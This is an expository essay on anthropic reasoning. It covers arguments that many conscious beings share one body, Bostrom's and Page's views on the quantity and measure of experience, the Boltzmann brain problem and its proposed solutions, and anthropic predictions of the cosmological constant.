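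- Any collection of material things makes up a further material thing. Barack Obama's sunglasses and the planet Jupiter make up one, though nobody has a name for it.
- A person is a material thing with finitely many smallest parts.
- Whether a thing is conscious depends only on how it is arranged internally, and not on its surroundings or on what it would do in other circumstances.

If Obama lost one skin cell, he would still be conscious. The rest of him already exists, and it is arranged internally just as he would be without that cell, so it must be conscious now. The same argument applies to removing almost any small part of him, or of his brain if only brains are conscious.

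A thing with *n* smallest parts has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 parts in all, counting every combination, so one extra smallest part roughly doubles the number. Of the two philosophers, called Heavy and Light, Heavy weighs about 20 kilos more. At about 10<sup>26</sup> atoms per kilo, Heavy has at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> times as many parts as Light, a number with about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> digits. Nobody knows how many of these parts would be conscious, but the ratio between the two bodies would still be enormous.

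Builes and Hare give the example of a prisoner who is in either the West Prison or the East Prison. She thinks two hypotheses equally likely, that the West holds 99 times as many prisoners as the East and that the two hold the same number. If she learns that she is in the West, she should be 99/149, or about 66%, confident that the West holds more. If she learns that she is in the East, her confidence should fall to 1/51, or about 2%.

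Heavy and Light are in the same position. Each can set aside which of them he is, assign a credence P to the three views combined, and then remember which he is. If the three views are true, nearly all the conscious beings in the two bodies are in Heavy's, so Heavy's credence rises to about 2P/(1 + P) and Light's falls almost to zero. If P is 1/2, Heavy's credence rises to about 2/3.

Both of them are small compared with the heaviest man on Earth, called Mr. G. If he weighs even one gram more than his nearest rival, he has at least 2 to the power of 10<sup>23</sup> times as many parts as that rival, and far more than the rest of humanity combined. The largest whale has far more parts than he does. So the whale, if she could consider the three views, should perhaps be very confident of them, and everyone else should be almost certain that at least one is false.

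Limiting the reference class to beings who can ask the question excludes the whale but not Mr. G, because his conscious parts would ask whatever he asks. He should then be almost certain that the three views are true, and every other human should be almost certain that they aren't. SIA gives the stranger result that all people, whatever their weight, should be almost certain that the views are true, because if they are, even Light's body contains a vast number of beings in exactly Light's state instead of one.

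Builes and Hare don't treat this as a refutation of the views, and they disagree about where the argument fails. Light holds that learning just which person you are should never change your opinion about what the world is like. Double halfers likewise say that Beauty shouldn't change her opinion about the coin when she hears that it is Monday. Heavy accepts that such learning can change your opinion, but he counts the possibilities differently. On his view, asking "who am I?" means asking which beings are aware of exactly these things. All the conscious beings in one body are aware of the same things, so there are only two possible answers, the beings in Heavy's body and the beings in Light's, and each has probability 1/2. Anyone who rejects both replies has to accept that learning your weight can give you evidence about metaphysics.

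In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, the philosopher Brian Cutter starts from the premise that there is exactly one conscious being where you are. He argues that physicalism, roughly the view that everything about the mind is physical, implies that there are many, and so is false. His premise is attractive, but Heavy and Light would ask how anyone could check it, since each of the many beings would feel alone.

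### One experience or two

Even if many beings occupy one body, they might share a single experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two separate brains in exactly the same state have one experience or two. He argues for Duplication, the view that there are two experiences that feel the same. The alternative, Unification, is that both brains produce one experience.

He links the question to ethics. Under Unification, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so making the copy does no harm. Worse, if the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain.

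The other argument concerns evidence. In an infinite universe where the cosmic background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin, some scientists still measure 3.1 kelvin by chance. Under Duplication, experiences of measuring 2.7 kelvin are far more common, which explains why such a measurement is evidence that the temperature is 2.7 kelvin. Under Unification, each precise experience occurs exactly once, and there are presumably as many precise ways of seeing "3.1" as of seeing "2.7", so the frequencies of these experiences give no evidence about the temperature.

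The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) defended Unification by imagining two brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with identical sensory input, while a researcher swaps them a quarter at a time. If you begin as one of these brains, you never cross the table at any one moment, yet your brain ends up on the other side. He infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every moment the table holds two working brains, and each has an experience.

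Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. He says one experience becomes two when the insulation goes in, because the two halves could then carry out different computations if they received different inputs. Before that, current that met an obstacle in the upper half of a wire would flow round it through the lower half. By this test, Obama and Obama-minus-one-cell are not two minds, because neither can work independently of the other. Someone who adopts the test therefore has to give up the view that consciousness depends only on a thing's internal arrangement.

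Bostrom then supposes that the computer's components work only with a certain probability, but that on one lucky run each does exactly what a reliable component would have done. The run would produce an experience if the components were perfectly reliable, but not if they were purely random. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact degree of unreliability. Its parts would not drop out one by one either, since all the components are equally unreliable. He proposes that there can be a fractional quantity of experience, say 0.85 of a mind, though he allows that one could also call it indeterminate whether the experience occurs.

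The subject would not notice the change, because a pain whose quantity drops from 1 to 0.3 feels just as bad. Bostrom says there is less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. He uses this against an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. Chalmers thinks it implausible that the man's experiences would fade along the way, because he would be failing to notice that his bright reds had turned to tepid pink. On Bostrom's account, the quantity of the man's experience could fall while his reds stayed just as bright.

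Fractional quantities of experience would complicate the indifference principle. Suppose two clones have the same experience, so neither can tell which he is, but one has a brain so unreliable that it produces only half as much of it. Each clone should have a credence of 1/2 that his brain is the reliable one if we count clones, but 2/3 if we count quantity of experience.

### A measure for every perception

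Don Page's *Sensible Quantum Mechanics* (1995) had already proposed a theory in which every experience carries a weight. A perception is everything that someone is conscious of at once, and each set of perceptions has a measure. Every perception with a positive measure really occurs, so chance does not decide which ones occur. The measure of a set acts like a probability because it is the chance that a perception drawn at random would come from that set, though nobody makes the draw. In *Mindless Sensationalism*, Page (2001) compares this to the chance that a person alive in 2001 is the Queen of England, which is about one in six billion if all people count equally and much larger if they count by the weight of their crowns.

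The quantum state of the whole universe and a set of laws connecting physical states with experiences together determine the measure. Page expresses these laws as "awareness operators", one for each set of perceptions. The measure of a set is the expectation value, or quantum average, of its operator in the universe's state. If the operator picks out the brain states that go with certain perceptions, their measure equals the ordinary quantum probability of finding a brain in one of those states. Page does not claim to know the operators, and is suspicious of any detailed theory that specifies them.

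By his definition, perceptions with exactly the same content are one perception. This resembles Unification, but Bostrom's argument about the background radiation doesn't apply to his view, because each precise experience can occur just once while the experiences of measuring 2.7 kelvin have a much greater total measure than those of measuring other temperatures.

Nobody can sense the measure, or weight, of her own perception. Page says a toothache is equally painful whatever its weight. He imagines God spending more time creating some experiences than others, with no trace in any experience of how long it took. An observer may believe that her experience has a large weight, but that belief is part of the experience's content and would be the same if she were wrong. Page admits that he can't prove the weights are real. He accepts them because they would explain why his experience is orderly,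 if orderly experiences have more weight than chaotic ones.

### How typical is a perception?

To test a theory of this kind, Page needs to say how well it fits the one perception that an observer has. He calls the answer the perception's typicality. It is the share of the total measure that belongs to perceptions with a measure no greater than its own. For a theory with three perceptions:

| Perception | Measure | Perceptions with no greater measure | Typicality |
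|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.90 | *p*, *q* and *r* | 1 |
| *q* | 0.09 | *q* and *r* | 0.10 |
| *r* | 0.01 | *r* | 0.01 |

Typicality then takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Suppose your perception is *r*, and a rival theory with the same prior gives *r* the largest measure, so *r* has a typicality of 1 under that theory. Your credence in the theory in the table should then fall from 50% to about 1%.

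Page suspects that there are infinitely many possible perceptions, perhaps a continuous range of them. In a continuous range, each perception has measure zero, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point, so he does not use the measure itself as the likelihood. He instead ranks such perceptions by the density of the measure around them, which requires a further choice of how to measure the range.

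In *Information Loss in Black Holes and/or Conscious Beings?* (1994), Page concedes that he defines typicality "in a rather *ad hoc* way". Any ranking of perceptions would give its own version of typicality. He was tempted to rank them by complexity, and was surprised that his own perception seemed highly complicated but not infinitely so. Ranking them by measure instead has the advantage of using only what the theory already contains.

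Even with that ranking, there is more than one way to score a perception. Page points out that a typicality very close to 1 can look too good to be true, like a set of measurements suspiciously near the average. So he defines a "dual typicality" that is low when the ordinary typicality T is near either 0 or 1. If T varies continuously, the dual typicality is 1 − |1 − 2T|. Suppose one theory gives your perception a typicality of 0.99 and another gives it 0.50. Ordinary typicality favours the first theory by about two to one, but the dual typicalities are 0.02 and 1, which favour the second by fifty to one.

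The measure is also open to doubt, and Page considers theories in which it is some power *n* of the expectation value. With *n* = 2, the measures in the table become about 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001 after rescaling. An observer who has perception *p* gets a typicality of 1 under either rule, so she can't tell which is right. In a model with a bell-shaped distribution of perceptions, Page found that no single perception tightly limits *n* for someone who starts with an open mind about it. He prefers *n* = 1 because it is simplest, and he proposed an experiment to compare it with other values.

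Page gives a different answer to why you are not an insect. He speculates that more intelligent brains produce a greater measure of experience, which could outweigh the insects' numbers. He similarly suggests that even if self-replicating computers come to dominate the colonisation of the Galaxy, we might still expect to be human, because human brains may produce conscious experience much more efficiently.

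His definition of typicality doesn't support this reasoning. If every human and insect perception had the same measure, each would have a typicality of 1, and being human would be no surprise. The insect question arises only if we ask what share of the total measure is human. Assuming a billion insects per person and equal priors for four hypotheses about how much an insect's experience weighs, the answers are as follows.

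| Weight of an insect's experience compared with a human's | Human share of the measure | Credence after learning you are human |
|---|---|---|
| None (insects have no experiences) | 100% | 67% |
| One billionth | 50% | 33% |
| One thousandth | One in a million | About 1 in 1.5 million |
| Equal | One in a billion | About 1 in 1.5 billion |

So even if we put insects in the reference class, being human is not much evidence that they feel nothing, because it fits almost as well with their having experiences that weigh next to nothing. If the second row is true, a bee's pain is just as intense as it would be with a higher weight, since on Page's account the weight of an experience doesn't affect how it feels.

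## Boltzmann brains: observers whose experience misleads them

In Page's theory, an observer can't sense the weight of her experience, but she can usually trust what she learns from it about the world. Some cosmological theories put that trust in doubt by predicting Boltzmann brains, observers that form when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. Such a brain has memories of a life that never took place, and it thinks for a moment before falling apart. If a universe lasts long enough, its Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber its ordinary observers, who evolved on planets after a hot Big Bang. Some of the brains will be in exactly your subjective state.

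### How chance could make a brain

In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained the second law of thermodynamics using probability. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, nearly always rises because matter has far more disordered arrangements than orderly ones. Occasionally it falls, and the chance of a fall of size ΔS is proportional to e<sup>−ΔS</sup>. Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in lifeless equilibrium, and that we live after a rare fall.

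The physicist Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, recounts the flaw that Arthur Eddington found in 1931 in the idea that we owe our existence to a fluctuation from equilibrium. Small falls in entropy are exponentially more common than large ones, so if that idea were right, we should expect a universe as disordered as our existence allows. The smallest fluctuation that produces an observer is a lone brain. On a planet like ours, brains are more likely to arise by evolution, but making the planet from equilibrium would take a much larger fluctuation.

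The problem returned in 1998, when astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy, called the cosmological constant. If this energy never changes, matter will thin out until only empty space remains, which physicists call de Sitter space. According to quantum theory, de Sitter space has a tiny temperature, about 10<sup>−33</sup> electronvolts, so it resembles Boltzmann's eternal warm gas.

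Carroll estimates how often such a gas would make a brain, assuming that a brain needs at least 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> protons and neutrons. Dividing their energy by the temperature gives a ΔS of about 10<sup>66</sup>, so the rate is about e<sup>−10<sup>66</sup></sup>. A region the size of the observable universe that lasts as long as ours has so far would almost certainly produce none. If it lasts for e<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup> seconds, it produces about e<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup> brains, compared with 10<sup>124</sup> ordinary observers on Carroll's most generous count. These numbers are so extreme that the definition of a brain hardly affects whether there are almost no Boltzmann brains or almost every observer is one.

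### The next second

Suppose a theory predicts a million Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer in each subjective state, including yours. If you accept the theory and the indifference principle, you should be 99.9999% confident that you are a Boltzmann brain.

The theory also predicts what you will experience next. A Boltzmann brain's surroundings are unrelated to its memories, so even the brains that match you exactly will nearly all find the world dissolving around them. You should therefore be almost certain that within a second you will no longer be calmly reading. If you are still reading after that second, and you began with equal credence in this theory and in one without Boltzmann brains, your credence in the first should apparently fall to about one in a million. Page used the prediction this way in 2008, and suggested that empty space might have to decay within billions of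 years, before Boltzmann brains could come to dominate.

But all you have now is a memory of a quiet second, and we assumed that for every ordinary observer with that memory, a million brains have it too. Carroll illustrates this with a dialogue in which a scientist checks her radio telescope twice and finds that the background radiation from the Big Bang is still there. Her colleague answers that in such a universe nearly everyone who remembers checking twice is a fluctuation.

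These two answers use different ways of updating. Suppose one brain in a billion survives an orderly second. If you treat yourself as one continuing observer, surviving the second makes you 99.9% confident that you are ordinary, because out of a million brains you would expect only a thousandth of one to survive. If you instead ask anew at each moment which of the observers in your present state you are, you are again 99.9999% confident that you are a brain. The second method is hard to avoid here because you are also unsure whether you existed a second ago.

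### The Observation Equation

Most Boltzmann brains would not share our state, and a theory's critics and defenders disagree about whether those brains matter. *Are We Typical?* calls them irrelevant, as it does the Jovians. It counts only brains with exactly our data, because we might be one of them.

Bostrom (2002) had already found a difficulty with taking as our evidence only that our data exist somewhere. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, he points out that a black hole emits particles at random, so it has a minute chance of emitting anything, including a brain in any given state. He calls observers who arise this way freak observers. If the universe contains infinitely many black holes, every possible human observation occurs. Somebody is then just as certain to measure the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin under a theory that puts it at 3.1 as under the correct theory. Restricting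 the evidence to accurate measurements doesn't help, since chance can also produce a patch of space at 2.7 kelvin with a working instrument in it.

Bostrom's remedy is to use the fact that *we* measure 2.7 and to reason as if we were random observers. But SSA with everyone in the reference class leads to the doomsday argument and Adam's deer. *Anthropic Bias* therefore moves to the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, under which you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Different moments of one person's life may have different reference classes.

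The Observation Equation turns this into a calculation. For a hypothesis h and your total evidence e,

P(h | e) = Σ<sub>h and e</sub> P(w)/R ÷ Σ<sub>e</sub> P(w)/R.

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible observer-moment that has your evidence, and the sum in the numerator includes only those for which h is true. P(w) is again the prior probability of the moment's world, and R is the number of moments in that world that are in the moment's reference class.

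For example, suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates three people. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Each person can see only his own beard, and yours is black. Each person counts as one observer-moment. If all three are in the reference class, every black-bearded moment gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. There are two such moments on heads and one on tails, so your credence in heads is 2/3. If the reference class contains only people with your evidence, each of the two black-bearded people on heads gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the one on tails gets 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Heads and tails then have the same total weight, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

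Bostrom rejects the second answer because such a narrow class would also prevent a measurement of 2.7 kelvin from favouring the theory that predicts it. He needs a class wider than the narrowest, but not so wide that Adam can expect a deer. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the next chapter, adds that a class only slightly wider than the narrowest is enough to deal with freak observers. Bostrom suspects that the choice within these limits will remain partly subjective.

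Bostrom also has to explain how someone can change classes halfway through an experiment. In God's Coin Toss, suppose that everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. In the dark, a man's credence in heads is 1/2. If the moments in the light have classes of their own, it is still 1/2 after he sees that his beard is black. Bostrom denies that the man must update his earlier credences by conditioning on the beard's color, because he has also lost the information that his present moment is in the dark. This explains why the rule doesn't contradict itself, but the problem of the narrowest class remains, because a man in the dark whose credence in heads is 1/2 can expect it to average 5/8 after the light comes on.

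### When the brains are in the majority

Bostrom concludes that we can ignore freak observers for practical purposes if a theory makes them a small minority. We can also apply the equation to a theory in which they are the majority. Suppose two theories have equal priors, and ignore all observers except the following. One theory predicts a single ordinary observer in your state and no Boltzmann brains. The other predicts the same observer plus 10<sup>18</sup> brains, a million in each of a trillion different states, including yours.

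| Rule | Credence in the theory with brains |
|---|---|
| SSSA, all observers in the class | One in a trillion |
| SSSA, only those who match you except that they remember one of 21 temperatures for the background radiation | 4.5% |
| SSSA, only those in exactly your state | 50% |
| SIA | 99.9999% |

The first row shows the usual argument against such theories. Most brains have chaotic experiences, so an orderly experience like yours would be very unusual. The third row leaves out the chaotic brains, as *Are We Typical?* recommends. Carroll notes that SIA would cancel the penalty in the first row. If we count the brains that match you exactly, SIA more than cancels it and favours the theory by a million to one.

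Under every rule, though, if the theory with Boltzmann brains is true, you have about one chance in a million of being the ordinary observer. The choice of reference class may change how likely the theory is, but it doesn't improve those odds for someone who already accepts the theory on other evidence.

### Three premises that conflict

Avni (2022), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, considers such a person. She remembers learning of strong scientific evidence that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. For simplicity, either that is true or ordinary observers vastly outnumber brains. Three claims about what she should believe all look plausible:

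- **Science:** supposing that she is an ordinary observer, she should be confident that there are many brains, because the evidence she remembers is real.
- **Typicality:** supposing that there are many brains, she should be confident that she is one, and supposing that there are few, she should be confident that she isn't.
- **Unreliable:** supposing that she is a brain, she need not be confident that there are many, because her memories of the evidence arose by chance.

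We can see the conflict by taking "confident" to mean odds of at least 100 to 1 and giving a weight of 1 to the possibility that there are few brains and she is one of them.

| | She is ordinary | She is a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Few brains | 100 | 1 |
| Many brains | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Typicality requires the entry of 100, Science then requires 10,000, and Typicality requires 1,000,000. In the right-hand column, many brains are a million times likelier than few. So, conditional on being a brain, she must be confident that there are many brains, which contradicts Unreliable.

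Avni gives up Unreliable. He concludes that it may be rational to believe that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, and that cosmologists need not change their methods because of the puzzle. There is reason to think he is partly right. If you learned that you were a Boltzmann brain, that would be excellent evidence that such brains are common, whatever you remembered about physics. But it would support any theory that predicts many of them, so it would give you no reason to believe in the cosmological constant, which led cosmologists to predict the brains.

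Others give up Typicality. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen argues that if the universe began with very low entropy, a photograph or memory most likely originated in the event it represents. This is true of the universe's first few billion years. But the standard cosmological model already includes a low-entropy beginning, and if the empty era that follows lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, most copies of any photograph will form during that era.

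### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Carroll's solution amounts to giving up Science. He rejects the argument that most observers would be brains, that we are not brains, and that the theory must therefore be false, because nobody can observe that she is not a fluctuation. His own argument is about justification:

1. Observations and known physics support a theory.
2. The theory implies that nearly everyone with your data is a random fluctuation.
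3. Your memories of the observations, and your understanding of the physics, are then almost certainly accidents too.
4. You therefore have no good reason to believe the theory.

Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. It might be true, but nobody could both believe it and have good grounds for doing so. If you give it up, your evidence looks trustworthy again and so supports it again. Carroll breaks the circle by giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. Similarly, Bostrom wrote in a 2002 footnote that untestable theories of a vast universe "would seem self-undermining".

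Avni objects that this would radically change scientific method. Astronomers might gather strong evidence that the universe will expand forever, and for other claims that, together with this one, imply a vast number of Boltzmann brains. Carroll would have to accept the evidence for each claim but not let it affect his view on whether the brains exist. He can answer that cosmologists should then suspect one of the claims, and he does advise them to modify their models until the problem disappears. This is sensible advice to a working physicist, but it assumes that we can understand the universe, which the theory puts in doubt.

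Azhar and colleagues agree that the theories undermine themselves, but not that we should give them a low prior. They see no logically sound way to rule out that we are brains. They reject theories dominated by brains because such theories are useless for science, not because they are false. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory on which only one in a million observers in your state is ordinary, and 1% confident in a theory on which all of them are. There are three possibilities:

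- The theory without brains is true and you are ordinary: 1%.
- The theory with brains is true and you are ordinary: about 0.0001%.
- The theory with brains is true and you are a brain: about 99%.

Only an ordinary observer can do science. If you are one, the theory without Boltzmann brains is about 10,000 times likelier than the theory with them, even though you strongly favoured the second theory at first. There is no point in developing that second theory, because if it is true, your work on it is almost certainly worthless.

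This is a good reason for choosing what to work on, but it leaves your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain at about 99%. Page thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning can lower it, because a Boltzmann brain is so unlikely to have orderly observations. Azhar and colleagues reply that his argument seems to require that a reader could check it even if she were a Boltzmann brain.

### Assuming that we are not brains

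Srednicki and Hartle ask how we know that we are not Boltzmann brains, and answer that "we do not know". They suggest assuming that we are not, which their xerographic distribution can express by giving weight only to places close enough to a Big Bang. Under this assumption, a theory with many Boltzmann brains predicts an orderly future, and each successful prediction supports both the theory and the assumption.

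Carroll objects that this distribution sorts observers by whether their evidence of a Big Bang is genuine, which none of them can check. He accepts distributions that exclude observers whose data differ from ours, since we can tell that we are not among them. Azhar and colleagues also dispute the claim that a uniform distribution would make no firm predictions. The laws of physics govern Boltzmann brains as well, and the theory predicts that a typical Boltzmann brain will see its surroundings dissolve. It is also unclear how successful predictions could support the assumption, because Boltzmann brains remember successful predictions too.

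Adlam considers how you should bet on whether you are a Boltzmann brain. If you want to maximize the total winnings of everyone in your state, you should bet that you are one. But nearly all the brains will vanish before they can collect, so you might reasonably care only about the observers who persist. You would then always bet that you are not a brain, as if your credence in being one were zero. As with her caring measure for copies, Adlam thinks rationality permits either choice, and that nothing compels you to believe you are probably a brain.

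You can ignore the brains in a bet that pays out later because their lives are so short. But some rewards are immediate. Suppose you can spend the next second enjoying a happy memory or starting a dull job that will eventually bring you a hundred times as much pleasure. If a million brains share your state and you care about them all equally, you should enjoy the memory. To choose the job, you have to discount the brains' pleasure as well as their winnings, even though you might be one of them.

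Two works approach the problem without counting Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) argues that you are a "self state", a body of information that ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains both represent, rather than either of them, and that it is a category mistake to ask which piece of matter you really are. You can still ask which self state will come next, for instance what the next hundred bits of information you receive will be. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains, someone who starts with no preference among possible patterns would have to conclude that she is probably one. With a universal prior, which favours patterns that a short computer program can generate, she would make ordinary predictions even if she knew that her universe was full of Boltzmann brains. There would then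 be no reason to judge a theory by how many Boltzmann brains it predicts.

This is less arbitrary than the distribution Srednicki and Hartle propose, because the same prior applies to every problem and nobody designed it to exclude Boltzmann brains. But it favors order from the start, so it can't persuade someone who doubts she is entitled to expect order. Its defenders also need to explain why the number of observers seems to matter in other cases, such as the one with 999 copies behind blue doors and one behind a red door.

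### Whether empty space makes brains

The puzzle disappears if de Sitter space doesn't produce brains. Carroll, Kim Boddy and Jason Pollack argue in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) that it doesn't. Physicists use the word "fluctuation" both for something that happens over time, such as a gas briefly becoming more orderly, and for the spread of possible values in a quantum state. An undisturbed electron in an atom, for example, has no exact position, but it isn't jumping about. The quantum state of empty de Sitter space doesn't change with time. A particle detector there would register heat, but there is no detector, so nothing happens and no brain forms.

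The argument depends on what counts as an event in a quantum state. The physicist Seth Lloyd has shown that one can describe even an unchanging state as a set of consistent histories in which all sorts of events take place. If that is enough for an event to be real, Boltzmann brains are inevitable in almost any cosmology. Carroll considers this a loophole worth further study.

The argument also requires the universe to settle into the unchanging state. Some physicists think that a complete theory of de Sitter space describes only the region inside an observer's horizon, and that this region has a finite number of independent quantum states, about e<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup>. Such a system never settles permanently, and given enough time it fluctuates into brains. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) concedes that theories of this kind have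 a Boltzmann brain problem. They may avoid the problem if the laws of physics also allow a form of empty space with no energy, because the number of states is then infinite.

Empty space could also decay before many brains form. Bubbles of a lower-energy vacuum would appear and grow at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything they reached. But the space between the bubbles would keep expanding, so some of it would survive forever and go on making brains unless roughly one bubble appeared every ten billion years in each region the size of the observable universe. Carroll puts the chance of such a bubble reaching the Earth during a human lifetime at about one in a hundred million.

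In 2026, Azhar and colleagues still used the standard cosmological model with a perfectly stable vacuum as their example of a theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate. They left aside what is real in a quantum state, saying they don't fully understand how the classical world emerges from it. If Carroll, Boddy and Pollack are right, fluctuations can produce brains only while the universe is still settling down, and at a rate of e<sup>−10<sup>66</sup></sup> they would produce hardly any.

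## The cosmological constant: checking how typical a measured value is

The cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that might keep producing Boltzmann brains, is also the best-known quantity that physicists have tried to predict by assuming that they are typical observers. Astronomers have measured it, so we can compare the prediction with the measured value, whereas nobody can count Jovians or future humans to check an anthropic credence.

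The energy density of the cosmological constant stays the same as space expands, and is now a little more than twice the average density of matter. *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, 1998) reports that crude estimates from particle physics put it some 120 orders of magnitude higher than the density of matter. Physicists know of no accepted principle that would make it as small as the measured value without making it zero.

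### Why galaxies need a small constant

Galaxies grew from regions that were slightly denser than average in the early universe. Gravity slowed the expansion of such a region until it stopped and collapsed. The energy of empty space has the opposite effect. Once it outweighs matter, expansion speeds up, and a region that has not yet begun to collapse never will. Take a round region whose density exceeded the average by a fraction δ when the first atoms formed. It collapses only if

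δ³ ≥ 1.458 × ρ<sub>V</sub>/ρ,

where ρ<sub>V</sub> is the density of vacuum energy and ρ is the average density of matter at that time. If the constant were eight times larger, a region would need twice the excess density to collapse, and such regions are rarer.

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg set an upper limit on the cosmological constant by requiring it to be small enough for galaxies to form. If the constant varies from one part of a vast universe to another, only the parts where galaxies can form will contain anyone to measure it. His limit was just a few orders of magnitude above what observations then allowed. *Categorizing Different Approaches to the Cosmological Constant Problem* (2004) credits him with predicting that astronomers would soon find a constant above zero, which they did in 1998.

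The largest cosmological constant that allows galaxies to form is a poor guide to what anyone should expect to measure. Some galaxies formed when matter was more than 125 times as dense as it is now, so the constant could be about a hundred times the present density of matter and a few galaxies would still have had time to form. But *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* (2005) points out that most observers live where galaxies are plentiful, so few would measure a value near the limit.

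### What a typical astronomer would measure

To predict a value, physicists treat the parts of the multiverse with different constants as separate universes and proceed in three steps.

1. Give each possible value of the constant a prior, which is the share of universes that have it.
2. Multiply the prior by the number of observers in a universe with that value.
3. Work out what share of all observers measure a value no higher than ours.

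With all these observers in the reference class, SSA and SIA agree on the result, because the universes exist together in one multiverse.

The usual prior is flat, meaning that every value in the habitable range is equally common, because that range is tiny compared with the energies of particle physics and nothing known in fundamental physics singles out zero. Martel and colleagues compare the constant to temperatures in the Antarctic ice. Their distribution has to stop at absolute zero and at the melting point of ice, but there is no reason to expect anything special at zero degrees Fahrenheit. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) still uses the flat prior, on the grounds that it hardly depends on which deeper theory is right.

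For the second step, Martel and colleagues assumed that the number of astronomers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. The constant barely affects matter once it has collapsed. They modelled each dense region as a sphere surrounded by an equal volume of emptier space, and took the range of early densities from satellite measurements of the background radiation.

Their answer depends on the smallest object that can produce astronomers. Assuming a present expansion rate close to the measured one, if observers need the bright part of a galaxy like the Milky Way, our vacuum energy would be at the median if it were 6.1 times the present density of matter. The figure is 12.1 if a star cluster is enough, and 4.0 if observers need a small group of galaxies. The evidence at the time was equivocal but pointed to a value of at most 3. They concluded that our constant was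 below the median but reasonably likely. They also said that a measured value more than a hundred times smaller than the average would count against their argument.

### Half a percent

Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, repeat the exercise with stars instead of galaxies. Their model calculates how much gas gathers in clumps of dark matter, how fast it cools and how much of it becomes stars, from the beginning of star formation into the infinite future. They run it for cosmological constants from zero to 100,000 times the value we measure.

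Our universe will eventually turn 23% of its ordinary matter into stars, close to the maximum of 27%, which occurs when the cosmological constant is a tenth of ours. But the median observer measures a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5% of observers measure a value at or below ours.

The flat prior causes most of this. Values between 100 and 500 times ours cover a range 400 times as wide as the values below ours, and universes in that range still turn at least 2.7% of their matter into stars. They therefore contain at least 40 times as many stars as all the universes with a constant no larger than ours. If these figures are right, the explanation fails by Martel and colleagues' standard.

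Sorini and colleagues compare their result with earlier calculations that also used a flat prior and counted observers per unit of matter.

| Calculation | Stand-in for observers | Median constant (ours = 1) | Observers with our value or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoh and colleagues, 2017 | Stars 15 billion years after the Big Bang | 9–12 | 7–10% |
| Barnes and colleagues, 2018 | Stars formed, with a delay for life to evolve | 59 | 1.9% |
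| Oh and colleagues, 2022 | Stars formed in a simulation | 8 | 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues | All stars that will ever form | 539 | 0.5% |

All four put our constant on the low side, but 0.5% is low enough to be a concern and 13% is not. Part of the difference may come from black holes, which can stop a galaxy forming stars by heating or expelling its gas. In the simulations in *The impact of dark energy on galaxy formation* (2017), black holes dramatically reduce star formation at late times. Sorini and colleagues do not model this effect separately, and in their model most stars in universes with a large constant form in the far future. Including the effect might remove many of those stars and raise the 0.5%.

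The models also differ on how the constant affects star formation in our own universe. In the 2017 simulations, it reduces the number of stars that will ever form by about 15%. In the 2024 model, a universe without the constant turns only about 9% of its matter into stars, and our constant more than doubles that share. Until astronomers settle whether the constant increases or reduces star formation, the 0.5% is weak evidence against the multiverse.

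### Counting observations instead of stars

Barnes and colleagues tried three assumptions about when life appears: a fixed delay after stars form, a link to the lifetimes of stars, and a link to the heavy elements that planets need. The median ranged only from 45 to 59, so the choice among them matters little.

Our value of the cosmological constant is surprisingly small if we count stars, but a different kind of stand-in can reverse this result. Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (2006), weight each universe by the largest number of observations that anyone in it could ever make. A large constant separates galaxies sooner and leaves a civilisation with less energy to collect, so this weighting favours small constants and makes a value at least as large as ours extremely improbable. With the same weighting, *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*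 (2006) finds that we should expect a constant close to zero.

There is a reason for this choice. Someone who treats herself as a random observer-moment should give more weight to a civilisation that lasts longer, since it contains more moments. But the maximum number of observations is a limit set by physics, and nobody knows how close any civilisation comes to it. Stars are a better guide to how many people live in a universe, though perhaps not to how much they experience.

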